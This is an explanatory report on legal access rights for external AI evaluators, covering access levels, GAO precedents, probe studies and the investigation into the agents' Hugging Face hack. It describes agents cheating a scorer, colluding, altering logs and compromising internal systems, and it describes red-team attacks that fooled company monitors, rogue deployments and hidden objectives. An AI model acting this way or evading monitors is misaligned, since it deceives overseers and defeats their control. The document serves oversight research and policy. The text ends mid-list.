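# Legal access rights for external AI evaluators, and how disputes over access unfold

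## External AI evaluation and the parts of an access right

In external AI evaluation, people outside the company that built an AI model test the model and examine the safety practices around it. They look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving users. They also check whether the company's claims about its safeguards are true. Most external evaluators see only what the company agrees to show them. An access right is instead a legal entitlement to access records, systems or people, which the holder can enforce if access is refused.

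### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a prominent private nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It wants to know whether AI developers are on track to lose control of these agents. METR accepts no payment from AI companies but does accept free use of their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on particular models between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve of them marked as partnerships with the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which their Chinese developers put online for anyone to download, so METR did not need permission to evaluate them.

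Governments have evaluators too. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models before release, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Some evaluators are businesses: a letter to OpenAI from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) names the firm Irregular as one of the company's outside evaluators. AI still has almost no auditing profession with standard terms and reports, like the one that checks company accounts. Brundage and colleagues want one. They report that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had the same access as any member of the public, and the few with more got it through one-off confidential contracts.

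### What they ask to see

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Companies guard them because anyone with a copy can run, inspect and modify the model. An evaluator can still do a good deal without a copy, by working through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the company's machines. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts such arrangements by depth of access. With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model questions and reads its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal computations. With white-box access, the evaluator sees all of those computations and can also retrain the model to see how it then behaves.

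Logs are stored records of what a model and its users or operators did, including transcripts of the model's reasoning and actions. They can be very long. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The material for METR's investigation included about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for one another, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Evaluators need the logs to establish what a model did during such an incident, because testing the same model again can only show what it is able to do.

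Internal evaluations are the tests and risk assessments that a company runs on its own models, together with the underlying data and drafts. The company chooses which parts to publish, so an evaluator who can also read the unpublished material, including drafts, may spot tests that the company ran badly or never ran.

Companies have reasons to hold all this back, and some of the reasons are good. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite trade secrets and the privacy of people whose data a model or its records may contain, and they point out that even black-box access can help an outsider copy a model or extract its training data. Charnock and colleagues add the staff time that a secure arrangement takes. From the other side, people who answered a US government consultation named lack of access as one of the "chief barriers to AI accountability",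 as NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) records. (NTIA is the agency that advises the President on telecommunications policy.)

### What happens when the company says no

Evaluators can get access by permission, by contract or by legal right. The evaluators' work looks much the same under all three when the company cooperates, but the three differ when it refuses access.

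An evaluator whose access depends only on a developer's permission cannot contest a refusal. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, and a year later AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported that METR seemed to have had no special access since. METR's own list is consistent with that account, as it shows no model report between March 2023 and August 2024. Developers can also choose to give more access, but doing so one year does not entitle evaluators to it the next. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint exercise that offered more direct access to non-public information than earlier ones had, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

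The requester's prominence doesn't help much either. The August letter from Casar's office, signed by 29 members of Congress, asked OpenAI to publish the logs of the Hugging Face incident and answer 23 questions by 24 August. The letter cited no power to compel an answer, and individual members of Congress have none. OpenAI replied a week late and without the logs. On 2 September, Casar (2026) wrote, "Your response was insufficient," and set a new deadline. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* also reported inquiries by 42 state attorneys general and Senator Josh Hawley. Those inquiries are different because attorneys general and Senate committees can issue subpoenas.

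A contract protects an evaluator better than permission does, because the evaluator can sue for breach if the company withholds logs it promised. But the evaluator can sue only over what the company promised, and the company helped write those promises. METR did its 2023 work under non-disclosure agreements, and says in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it had found. The usual remedy for breach is also a poor fit, because courts mostly award money for losses, and an evaluator who charges no fee will struggle to show one. Evaluators also have future contracts to consider. METR says in its report on the incident that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that worry about discouraging them from inviting outsiders again affected some of its judgment calls in drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

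A legal right of access does not depend on the company's agreement. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), said that government investigators arrive at plane crashes with authority to compel evidence, whereas, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". In 1921, Congress created a legal right of access for what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch on Congress's behalf. Under the present statute, the GAO can take an agency to court for its records. The holder of such a right may still wait a long time for the documents, or never get them, but a refusal has legal consequences. How serious they are depends on how the right is drafted.

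### Six parts of an access right

Suppose an AI company is testing an agent, the agent gets onto the open internet, and a government institute writes to ask for the logs. What happens next depends on six parts of the law behind the request: who holds the right of access, what it covers, how the holder must demand access, what exceptions apply, how the right is enforced, and what may be published.

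The *holder* is whoever may demand access. If the statute names only the institute, a nonprofit with better specialists cannot request the weekend's logs itself and can see them only if the institute hires it. If the statute instead names "any qualified evaluator", the company and the evaluator will argue over who is qualified.

*Scope* is what the holder may see. If the statute covers "records of safety incidents", the company can reply that the weekend was a test that went slightly wrong, so there was no incident and no records of one. Older wording causes a different problem. The 1921 statute, as quoted in Fisher's *The Politics of Executive Privilege* (2004), gave GAO access to "any books, documents, papers, or records" of a department, which are all things an auditor reads. A right to records doesn't let the institute put the same agent back in the same situation to see whether it escapes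 again, or ask the engineers what they noticed on the Saturday, though it may want to do both.

The *demand procedure* turns a request into an obligation with a deadline. Under GAO's current statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *31 USC 716*, GAO can send the head of an agency a written request (the demand letter) stating its legal authority and reason for the inspection. The agency head then has 20 days to describe what the agency is withholding and why. Without such a deadline, the AI company could delay indefinitely without refusing, by saying every month that its staff are still collecting the files. The institute also has to worry that the company's systems may delete old logs automatically, which is less of a concern with paper records. Arnold and Llerena note that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records after an accident. An AI statute would need a similar requirement that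 takes effect no later than the day the letter arrives.

Next the company hands over the logs with half the pages missing. It says the missing pages contain customers' conversations and details of how it trains its models. The law's *exceptions* determine whether it may withhold them. A law can exempt a whole class of records or bodies (a carve-out), let the company black out particular lines, or allow no withholding and have the institute read the sensitive pages in a locked room on the company's premises. Who decides whether an exception applies matters just as much. If the company alone judges what counts as a trade secret, the institute cannot tell whether the exception was used properly, because the evidence is on the missing pages.

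*Enforcement* is what the institute can do once the deadline has passed. It might ask a court to order the company to produce the logs. It might impose a fine, although a company with billions in revenue may pay a small one and keep withholding the logs. It might have the power to stop the company from releasing the model until it produces the logs, which would give the company a reason to hurry. The mildest sanction is to tell others about the refusal. GAO's statute also provides for this by letting the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, report the matter to the President and Congress when the 20 days run out.

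The last part is *publication*. Suppose the institute does get the logs and finds that the agent tried to erase its tracks. If the company may redact any non-public information from the report, outsiders will learn about the erasing only if the company lets them. Freedom to publish also matters when the institute gets nothing, because it can then state that missing evidence prevented a conclusion. Auditors call such a statement a scope limitation. GAO reported one in 1996, saying that a lack of cooperation from the CIA and other bodies had "significantly impaired" its review of intelligence estimates on foreign missiles.

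One weak part can make an access right ineffective even when the other parts are strong. For example, a right to every log the company holds is of little use if the company has no deadline for handing them over. Exceptions that cover everything an evaluator wants to see have a similar effect, even if the procedure is fast and the fines are heavy.

### Why government auditors, and where the comparison fails

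Disputes over access for AI evaluators go back only a few years and hardly any involved a legal right, whereas US government auditors have had access disputes for a century. GAO is the oldest of these auditors. Its head, the Comptroller General, is unusually independent. The President appoints the Comptroller General to a single 15-year term, with the Senate's consent, from candidates recommended by a congressional commission (Congressional Research Service, 2005). For its first decades, GAO mainly checked whether spending was lawful and adequate. After the Second World War, according to GAO's *History*, it moved towards reviewing how well agencies and their programs worked, which required a wider range of papers. Inspectors general are independent auditors and investigators inside individual federal agencies. Contract auditors examine the books of private companies that sell to the government,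 especially to the military.

In this record, broadly worded access rights often failed to produce documents. Fisher's review of disputes up to 2002 found refusals or long delays at the Defense Department, the State Department, the CIA, the FBI and the White House. In 1962 GAO gave up auditing the CIA's spending because it could not get the information. In 1975 the Comptroller General told a House committee that GAO did not know how much the country spent on intelligence. In 2001 GAO described its access problem at the FBI as the "most sustained and intractable" among the law enforcement agencies. Fisher's review focuses on conflicts, so it gives little indication of how many requests went through without trouble, and GAO told Congress in 1972 that most agencies cooperated well. But the conflicts are more informative for someone drafting an access right, because they show where such a right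 can fail.

The main limit of the comparison is that these auditors mostly examine public bodies and public money. The 1921 statute required the Comptroller General to investigate "all matters relating to the receipt, disbursement, and application of public funds" and government departments to supply the information. Congress gives agencies their money, so it has an obvious claim to know how they spend it. AI companies run mostly on money from investors and customers. A demand for their logs therefore needs another justification, most plausibly the danger to other people, which is why governments already inspect aircraft and chemical plants.

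A company can plead trade secrets and constitutional protections for private property and papers, which a federal department cannot. But a company cannot invoke executive privilege, and the President cannot declare its files to be foreign intelligence. Congress can cut the budget of an agency that refuses its auditors, but it has no such hold over a company unless the government is a customer. The cases about agencies are therefore better evidence of how refusals unfold, and of which wording prevents them, than of what a legislature may demand of a private firm. The cases about contract auditors are more relevant to that question, although a defense contractor has signed a contract and taken public money. GAO itself may also subpoena records from people outside the government.

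## What evaluators can establish with weights, logs and internal evaluations

Suppose the AI company whose agent got onto the internet tells the institute that the agent cannot break into a well-defended network, that it has no tendency to try, and that the company's monitors would stop it if it did. An evaluator who can only send the agent questions can test the first claim to some extent, the second a little and the third hardly at all. Deeper access lets the evaluator test more of what the company said, though some kinds of access help less than one might expect.

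### Outputs, settings and written reasoning

Black-box access works best for disproving a company's claim that its model lacks an ability. For example, an evaluator can set up a practice network and tell the agent to break in. If the agent succeeds, the evaluator has shown the claim is false without needing the weights. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the agent may have refused the task or a safety filter may have cut it off. Charnock and colleagues add that request limits can leave someone testing the public version with too few runs for a statistically meaningful result.

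The company can resolve some of these doubts by letting the evaluator change the settings. It can offer a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and switch off the filters around it. It can let the evaluator control how random the replies are, which also helps in checking the company's published scores, since those depend on the same setting. And it can share log-probabilities, which record how likely the model rated each possible next word. With these, an evaluator can see the probability of the right answer rise from 1% to 30% between two versions of a model, even if both versions still answer wrongly.

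Written reasoning helps with the claim about tendencies. If the agent gives up and writes that it is holding back because this looks like a test, the evaluator knows that it didn't fail from inability. Innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence, because a model can reach an answer for reasons it doesn't write down. It may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the limits of testing only the finished model shortly before release.

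### Looking inside the model

A language model computes its answer in layers. Each layer takes in a long list of numbers, transforms it using the weights and passes the result on. These intermediate numbers, called activations, can carry traces of things that the final text does not reveal.

How much this material helps depends on the question, as Goyal and colleagues found when they trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied access (how many of the audited model's layers a probe could see, starting from the output), data (how many queries the auditor could make) and compute (how many parameters the probe had), and ran each combination 64 times.

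They first estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, pushing some towards a wide gap and others towards a narrow one, and allowed 4 to 100 queries per estimate. Larger probes cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was reasonably large, while seeing inside the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from outputs alone, so an auditor with enough outputs can estimate it without seeing inside the classifier.

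The second task matters more for an access right because it concerns a developer that cheats. The developer receives a query but returns the model's response to a different query, chosen so that the prediction flips but still looks plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, which here is the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

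Across 1,500 classifiers, probes given only the yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5, regardless of how much data or compute they had. Adding the model's raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. The resulting average was only about 0.7, though it includes the probes with the least data and compute. More data helped little beyond about 100 queries per model. A developer can fake activations as well as predictions, but faking many layers consistently is harder than flipping one answer.

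For the third task they used four real language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and the probe had to say whether a reply was a lie. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong verdict on a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. Seeing one hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Data could partly stand in for access:

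| What the probe had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the language models did no better than chance. Extra layers made the results in that setting slightly worse, and more training transcripts usually hurt performance on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned quirks specific to the lies in their training data. The 0.67 is more relevant to a real evaluator than the 0.99, since nobody can collect labelled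 examples of an undiscovered deception.

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. They tried three tasks, only one of which involved language models, and that one used benchmark data. They expect other tasks to give different curves. A better probe might also do more with the same access, so their scores are a lower bound on what that access allows. The study also covers only activations. It found that seeing more layers stopped helping after a point, but it did not test what an evaluator gains from retraining the model or reading its training data.

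In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the automatic scorers that companies use during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model through an interface, did not.

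This is the most direct evidence that deeper access can reveal a bad tendency that questioning misses, but it comes from only one model and one losing team. Because the winning teams had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show which of the two a legislator should require.

### Retraining the model and reading its training data

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. The institute could fine-tune the company's agent on a few hundred solved hacking exercises and test it on the practice network again. If the agent now breaks in easily, it probably already had the ability and the company had trained it not to show it. That matters most if the weights might leak, because a thief could do the same fine-tuning. But fine-tuning changes the model, so it is a poor way to learn what the original tends to do.

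Training data can help explain where a tendency came from. Suppose the company blames the escape on a faulty exercise that rewarded the agent for getting around restrictions, and says it has removed the exercise. An evaluator could run a classifier over the training records to measure how often the agent got around restrictions and how much reward it received for doing so. A high count would be consistent with the company's explanation but wouldn't prove it.

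To prove that suspect data caused a behaviour, someone has to retrain a model without that data and see whether the behaviour goes away, which researchers call an ablation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR included both methods in its July 2026 proposal for investigating incidents, with ablations as an extra for especially thorough investigations. A right to read the data would not be enough for an ablation, because the evaluator would also need the company's computers or staff to do the training.

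### Logs, and why they need protection

Evaluators can use logs that include an agent's reasoning to establish what it did and to correct mistaken accounts of its goals. For example, The Decoder reported that the agents' goal in the Hugging Face incident was to steal test solutions, but METR read transcripts that included the agents' reasoning and concluded that their main goal seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

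Evaluators cannot tell from logs what the agent would have done if the network had been easier to break into, or if someone had told it to stop. The Hugging Face transcripts were also so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it described as "often-unreliable".

A duty to preserve logs may start too late if it begins only with the demand letter. According to The Decoder, at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour in the Hugging Face case before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. If a company deletes its logs after five days, the records of how such an incident began are gone before anyone knows to ask for them. So the law would need to set a minimum storage period for all agent logs, and suspend deletion altogether once an incident comes to light.

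The duty should also cover more than transcripts. To rerun the weekend, the institute needs the exact version of the model, its instructions and its software environment, all of which companies routinely replace.

The logs must also be accurate. METR found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined from one incident in 2026. An October 2026 entry in METR's *Updates* recommends treating the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

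One standard protection is to store each log entry with a short code computed from its contents and the previous entry's code. If an AI agent or the company later alters an entry, the evaluator can detect the change by recomputing the codes and comparing them with a copy that neither could have altered. This method doesn't detect entries that were false when they were recorded. To catch those, the evaluator has to compare the log with a record from a separate system, such as one of network traffic.

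### Internal evaluations and staff

How much an evaluator can learn from a company's internal evaluations depends on how much of the evaluation record the company shares. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". A reviewer who has only the report can spot a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence, or a risk the company overlooked. But if the company reports that a test found no sabotage in 500 runs, the reviewer has to trust that result.

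With the underlying results, evaluators could check whether the company left out another 200 runs. Charnock and colleagues see other uses for such material, including finding danger thresholds that the company set in the wrong place. They also want evaluators to keep access to a model version after newer ones replace it, so that others can repeat the tests.

The company's third claim, that its monitors would have stopped the agent, is mostly about how the company operates. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Its example is whether the monitors cover every place where the company uses the model. A company may promise full coverage in its written policy while the engineer who runs the monitors knows of a test cluster that nobody connected. An interview is the quickest way to find that out. But employees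 can be wrong, and they may be guarded about their employer, so the evaluator still has to check their answers against the logs.

Attacking the monitors is an even better test. METR lists two such exercises in 2026, each lasting three weeks. In the first, a METR employee tried to get past part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In the second, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, tried to get past OpenAI's. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities, which nobody could have found by questioning the model or reading a policy.

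Work like this is hard to do from outside the company. An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research considers this arrangement necessary for meaningful testing, because the Hugging Face incident and others like it arose long before there was a finished model to test. Apollo has a stake in the argument, as it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. Its point about timing still holds, because a right of access that begins when a company is about to release a model would miss whatever the model does in the company's own systems in the months before.

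### What a root-cause investigation needs

After a serious incident, the institute will want most of these kinds of access together. METR published its proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, in July, soon after the Hugging Face incident. As The Decoder summarises it, investigators should first establish what kind of misbehaviour took place: which models took part and under which safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded with one another, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators should then look for the cause by trying to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, and judge whether the developer's planned fix deals with the cause or only with the symptom.

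For this METR wants investigators to have:

- the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
- interviews with staff
- the ability to run classifiers over the training data

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests narrower early investigations to get basic facts out sooner. The Hugging Face investigation fell short of the list because, as Goyal and colleagues note, the investigators could not query the main model involved.

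Rerunning a model can be useful even when the transcripts already show it breaking into someone's servers, because a bad action can have an innocent explanation, such as an ambiguous instruction or a broken task. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post that calls this kind of follow-up "model forensics", reports that researchers who investigated worrying behaviour mostly found benign explanations. An investigator can test for one by clarifying the instruction and running the same situation again. If the agent then stays within its permitted limits, the company can defend itself with much stronger evidence than its own assurances, so companies can benefit from this kind of access too.

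Even an investigator with everything on METR's list may be unable to say how dangerous the model is. Cotra, who was given access as one of the investigators in the Hugging Face case, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. The lack of settled methods is also a reason not to write a fixed list of tests into an access right, since the best test of this risk may not have been invented yet.

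### White-box work without a copy of the weights

Companies reasonably worry about theft, and evaluators are targets too. METR says attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they got no sensitive information. Remote access and secure rooms both let an evaluator do white-box work without holding a copy of the weights.

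An evaluator might use a remote interface to request the activations at a certain layer while the model reads a certain text. The company's server runs the model and sends back only those numbers. Fine-tuning can work the same way. The evaluator uploads the examples, the server does the training, and the evaluator questions the retrained model through the interface. Even so, Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator can work out parts of a model's design from log-probabilities alone, so the company will want to record and limit what evaluators request.

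Secure rooms suit documents, training data and any work that the company will not allow over a network. The evaluator works at the company's premises, on its equipment, and leaves without copies. Charnock and colleagues describe further safeguards that other industries already use, such as screening and escorting visitors, giving them accounts that expire automatically, and recording every file they open. A company could also use such arrangements to slow an evaluator down, for instance by having only one room and a long waiting list.

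In both arrangements, the company runs the machines and could connect the interface to a better-behaved model, a weakness that will concern the evaluator more than the company. The manipulation task in the study by Goyal and colleagues covered a simple version of this trick, which the probes could not detect from predictions alone.

One remedy is for the company to deposit a digital fingerprint of the weights beforehand and then supply a zero-knowledge proof with each answer. This cryptographic proof can show that the answer came from the model with that fingerprint while revealing nothing else about the model. Another remedy is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer where the company's model and the evaluator's tests can run together while each side's material stays hidden from the other. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before companies can rely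 on them for large models. Until then, an evaluator could insist on an inspector in the server room or on penalties heavy enough to deter substitution.

### Levels of access

Several groups have tried to turn this into a scale that a contract or law could refer to. The starting point was *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), in which Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors need to see inside a model and also need "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code and data about how the company built and tested it.

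Charnock and colleagues, whose paper appeared in January 2026, define three levels for tests of dangerous abilities:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A release with a significant jump in abilities |
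| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step-change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of access, and it is often the scarcest. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The longest timeframe on Charnock and colleagues' scale is more than 20 working days.

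Brundage and colleagues, also in January 2026, grade how much confidence an audit justifies. The lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels rests on a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the company were trying to deceive its auditors. This scale fits the purpose of an enforceable right more closely than Charnock and colleagues' levels do, since evaluators will rely on the right mainly when a company is unwilling to cooperate. Charnock and colleagues' levels are easier to write into a statute, because a court can tell whether an evaluator received activations more easily than whether an audit could have withstood deception.

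A fixed level of access can still be wrong for a particular model. In the lie-detection task of Goyal and colleagues, probes that saw only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on one language model and 0.78 on another, so a rule that set access by the first model would have given an auditor of the second too little access. A drafter can partly avoid this by tying access to the question under investigation. The table below does that for the company's statement and for some other questions that evaluators ask. Controlled experiments support the rows on group differences, substitution, lies and hidden objectives. The other rows rest on the reasoning above and a few real investigations.

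| Evaluation question | Minimum access needed | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent do something dangerous? | Outputs, if it succeeds | If it fails, whether it was unable or held back |
| Does it still fail without refusals and filters? | A helpful-only version, adjustable settings and written reasoning | Abilities that further training would bring out |
| Could a thief with the weights bring out the ability? | Fine-tuning, which can be remote | What the original model tends to do |
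| Does the model treat two groups differently? | Outputs, with plenty of queries | Why it does so |
| Do the answers come from the right model and the right question? | Raw scores and activations, or a cryptographic proof | With activations, a skilled forgery |
| Is the model lying? | One layer of activations and labelled examples | Unfamiliar kinds of lie |
| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Weights and training data together, on the evidence so far | Whether either would be enough alone |
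| What did the agent do during an incident? | Complete logs, protected against deletion and alteration | What it would do in other circumstances |
| Why did it do that? | The same model and environment to rerun, logs, training data and staff interviews | The exact cause, unless someone retrains a model without the suspect data |
| Did the company test the model properly? | Internal evaluations with the underlying results and drafts | Risks that nobody thought to test |
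| Would the monitors have stopped the agent? | Staff interviews and permission to attack the monitors | Weaknesses that the testers missed |

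## How evaluators get access by agreement today

OpenAI publicly took responsibility for the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026. Eight days later it agreed to let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research. They started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. None of them had a legal right to access, so their investigation is an example of what evaluators get when the company sets the terms.

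### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. Almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI has said that its agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May and were still compromising the company's own systems after 13 July. METR reports that the agreement excluded both activities from the investigation.

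The two sides also agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

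METR's July proposal contained close equivalents of the first six questions, and OpenAI asked for the last. That last question was fair, because an estimated 30 to 40% of the test's target programs could not be broken into in the intended way, which pushed agents towards cheating. But the agreement left out three topics from METR's proposal that matter more for judging the models: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

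Because of these limits, the investigators could not pursue at least one good lead. A researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents accepted assignments from one another, but this was out of scope.

The access itself also fell short of METR's proposal:

| What METR's proposal asked for | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
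| The ability to run every model involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but not of the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning, most of them missing small parts |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Classifiers run over the training data | No study of how the behaviour arose in training |

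The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI staff extracted it. On their first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited the investigators back after they questioned in their first draft how the data had been put together, and again after they noted in their second draft that it was incomplete. On the last visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board.

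The investigators checked how complete this material was by picking 100 board messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other evaluators could use the same check whenever they receive two overlapping sets of records. Here both sets came from OpenAI, so the check was better suited to catching accidental omissions than deliberate ones.

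METR could not rule out that a few agents ran on other models, or that agents had altered records without anyone noticing. It was also unsure how far to trust its own analysis, because the AI agents that did most of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. Running them used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had lied.

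OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. The investigators had not seen it beforehand, and their remit did not include checking its claims. OpenAI's report covers events from the build-up to the attack through the days after it, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The public therefore has only the company's account of what happened inside OpenAI before and after the agreed dates.

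Critics said the investigating team was too small and its scope far too narrow. They particularly objected that the team had no access to the main model and that the investigation excluded the agents' wider compromise of OpenAI's systems. Some refused to call the report independent because OpenAI could redact non-public information from it and could decline to invite anyone next time.

OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the main model either. That suggests OpenAI was not singling out the outsiders, but a company that locks a model away after an incident could still unlock it for an investigation. OpenAI's report also omitted the exact prompt its staff gave the agents, and the company did not respond when Forlini asked about this. METR was more positive than the critics, saying the exercise "sets an excellent precedent".

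METR's praise and the critics' objections are compatible. The investigators' evidence on the seven questions was good and included the agents' unedited reasoning, which a company would normally keep secret. But they could say almost nothing about the questions OpenAI kept out of the agreement, and some of those matter more for whether the incident will happen again.

### The Frontier Risk Report

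METR had negotiated broader access earlier in the year, before the incident. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would escape their developers' control. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) announced that it had advised METR on structuring and negotiating the access agreements. Under these agreements, METR tested each company's models, reviewed non-public information and wrote a private report for each company. It then wrote a public report of more than 300 pages covering all four. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to the summary in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

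The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored agents internally and what misbehaviour they had seen. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains how some of this information affected its conclusions. METR wanted to know whether a company could catch a misbehaving agent by reading its reasoning, which would not work if the agent could reason at length without writing anything down. Information about the models' architecture showed that none of the companies' most capable models could do this, which an evaluator could hardly have established by asking the models questions.

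METR also wanted to know whether the companies had trained their models to produce reasoning that only looked understandable. For this, it relied on the companies' statements that they had not done so intentionally. An evaluator can therefore get strong evidence on one question while having to rely on the company's statements for another, even under the same agreement.

METR also drew on its three-week attack on Anthropic's monitors, in which a researcher playing a misbehaving AI agent disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat because they need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks.

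METR found that agents at the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one if the company was actively investigating. METR says its deep access let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats that its earlier projects needed. By comparison, its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 used a checklist of questions that OpenAI itself answered. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) notes that these answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

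This kind of exercise covers only companies that agree to join. Microsoft and xAI, for instance, were not among the four, though both have let the US government test their models. Participants also control part of what readers can check, because METR needs the company's approval to publish the non-public evidence behind a finding.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, during a week of public alarm about AI safety, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman both said they would welcome outside evaluators working inside their companies with employee-level access. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, responded with an open letter setting out conditions. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that dozens of people signed the letter, including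 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

The signatories want embedded evaluators to have:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors
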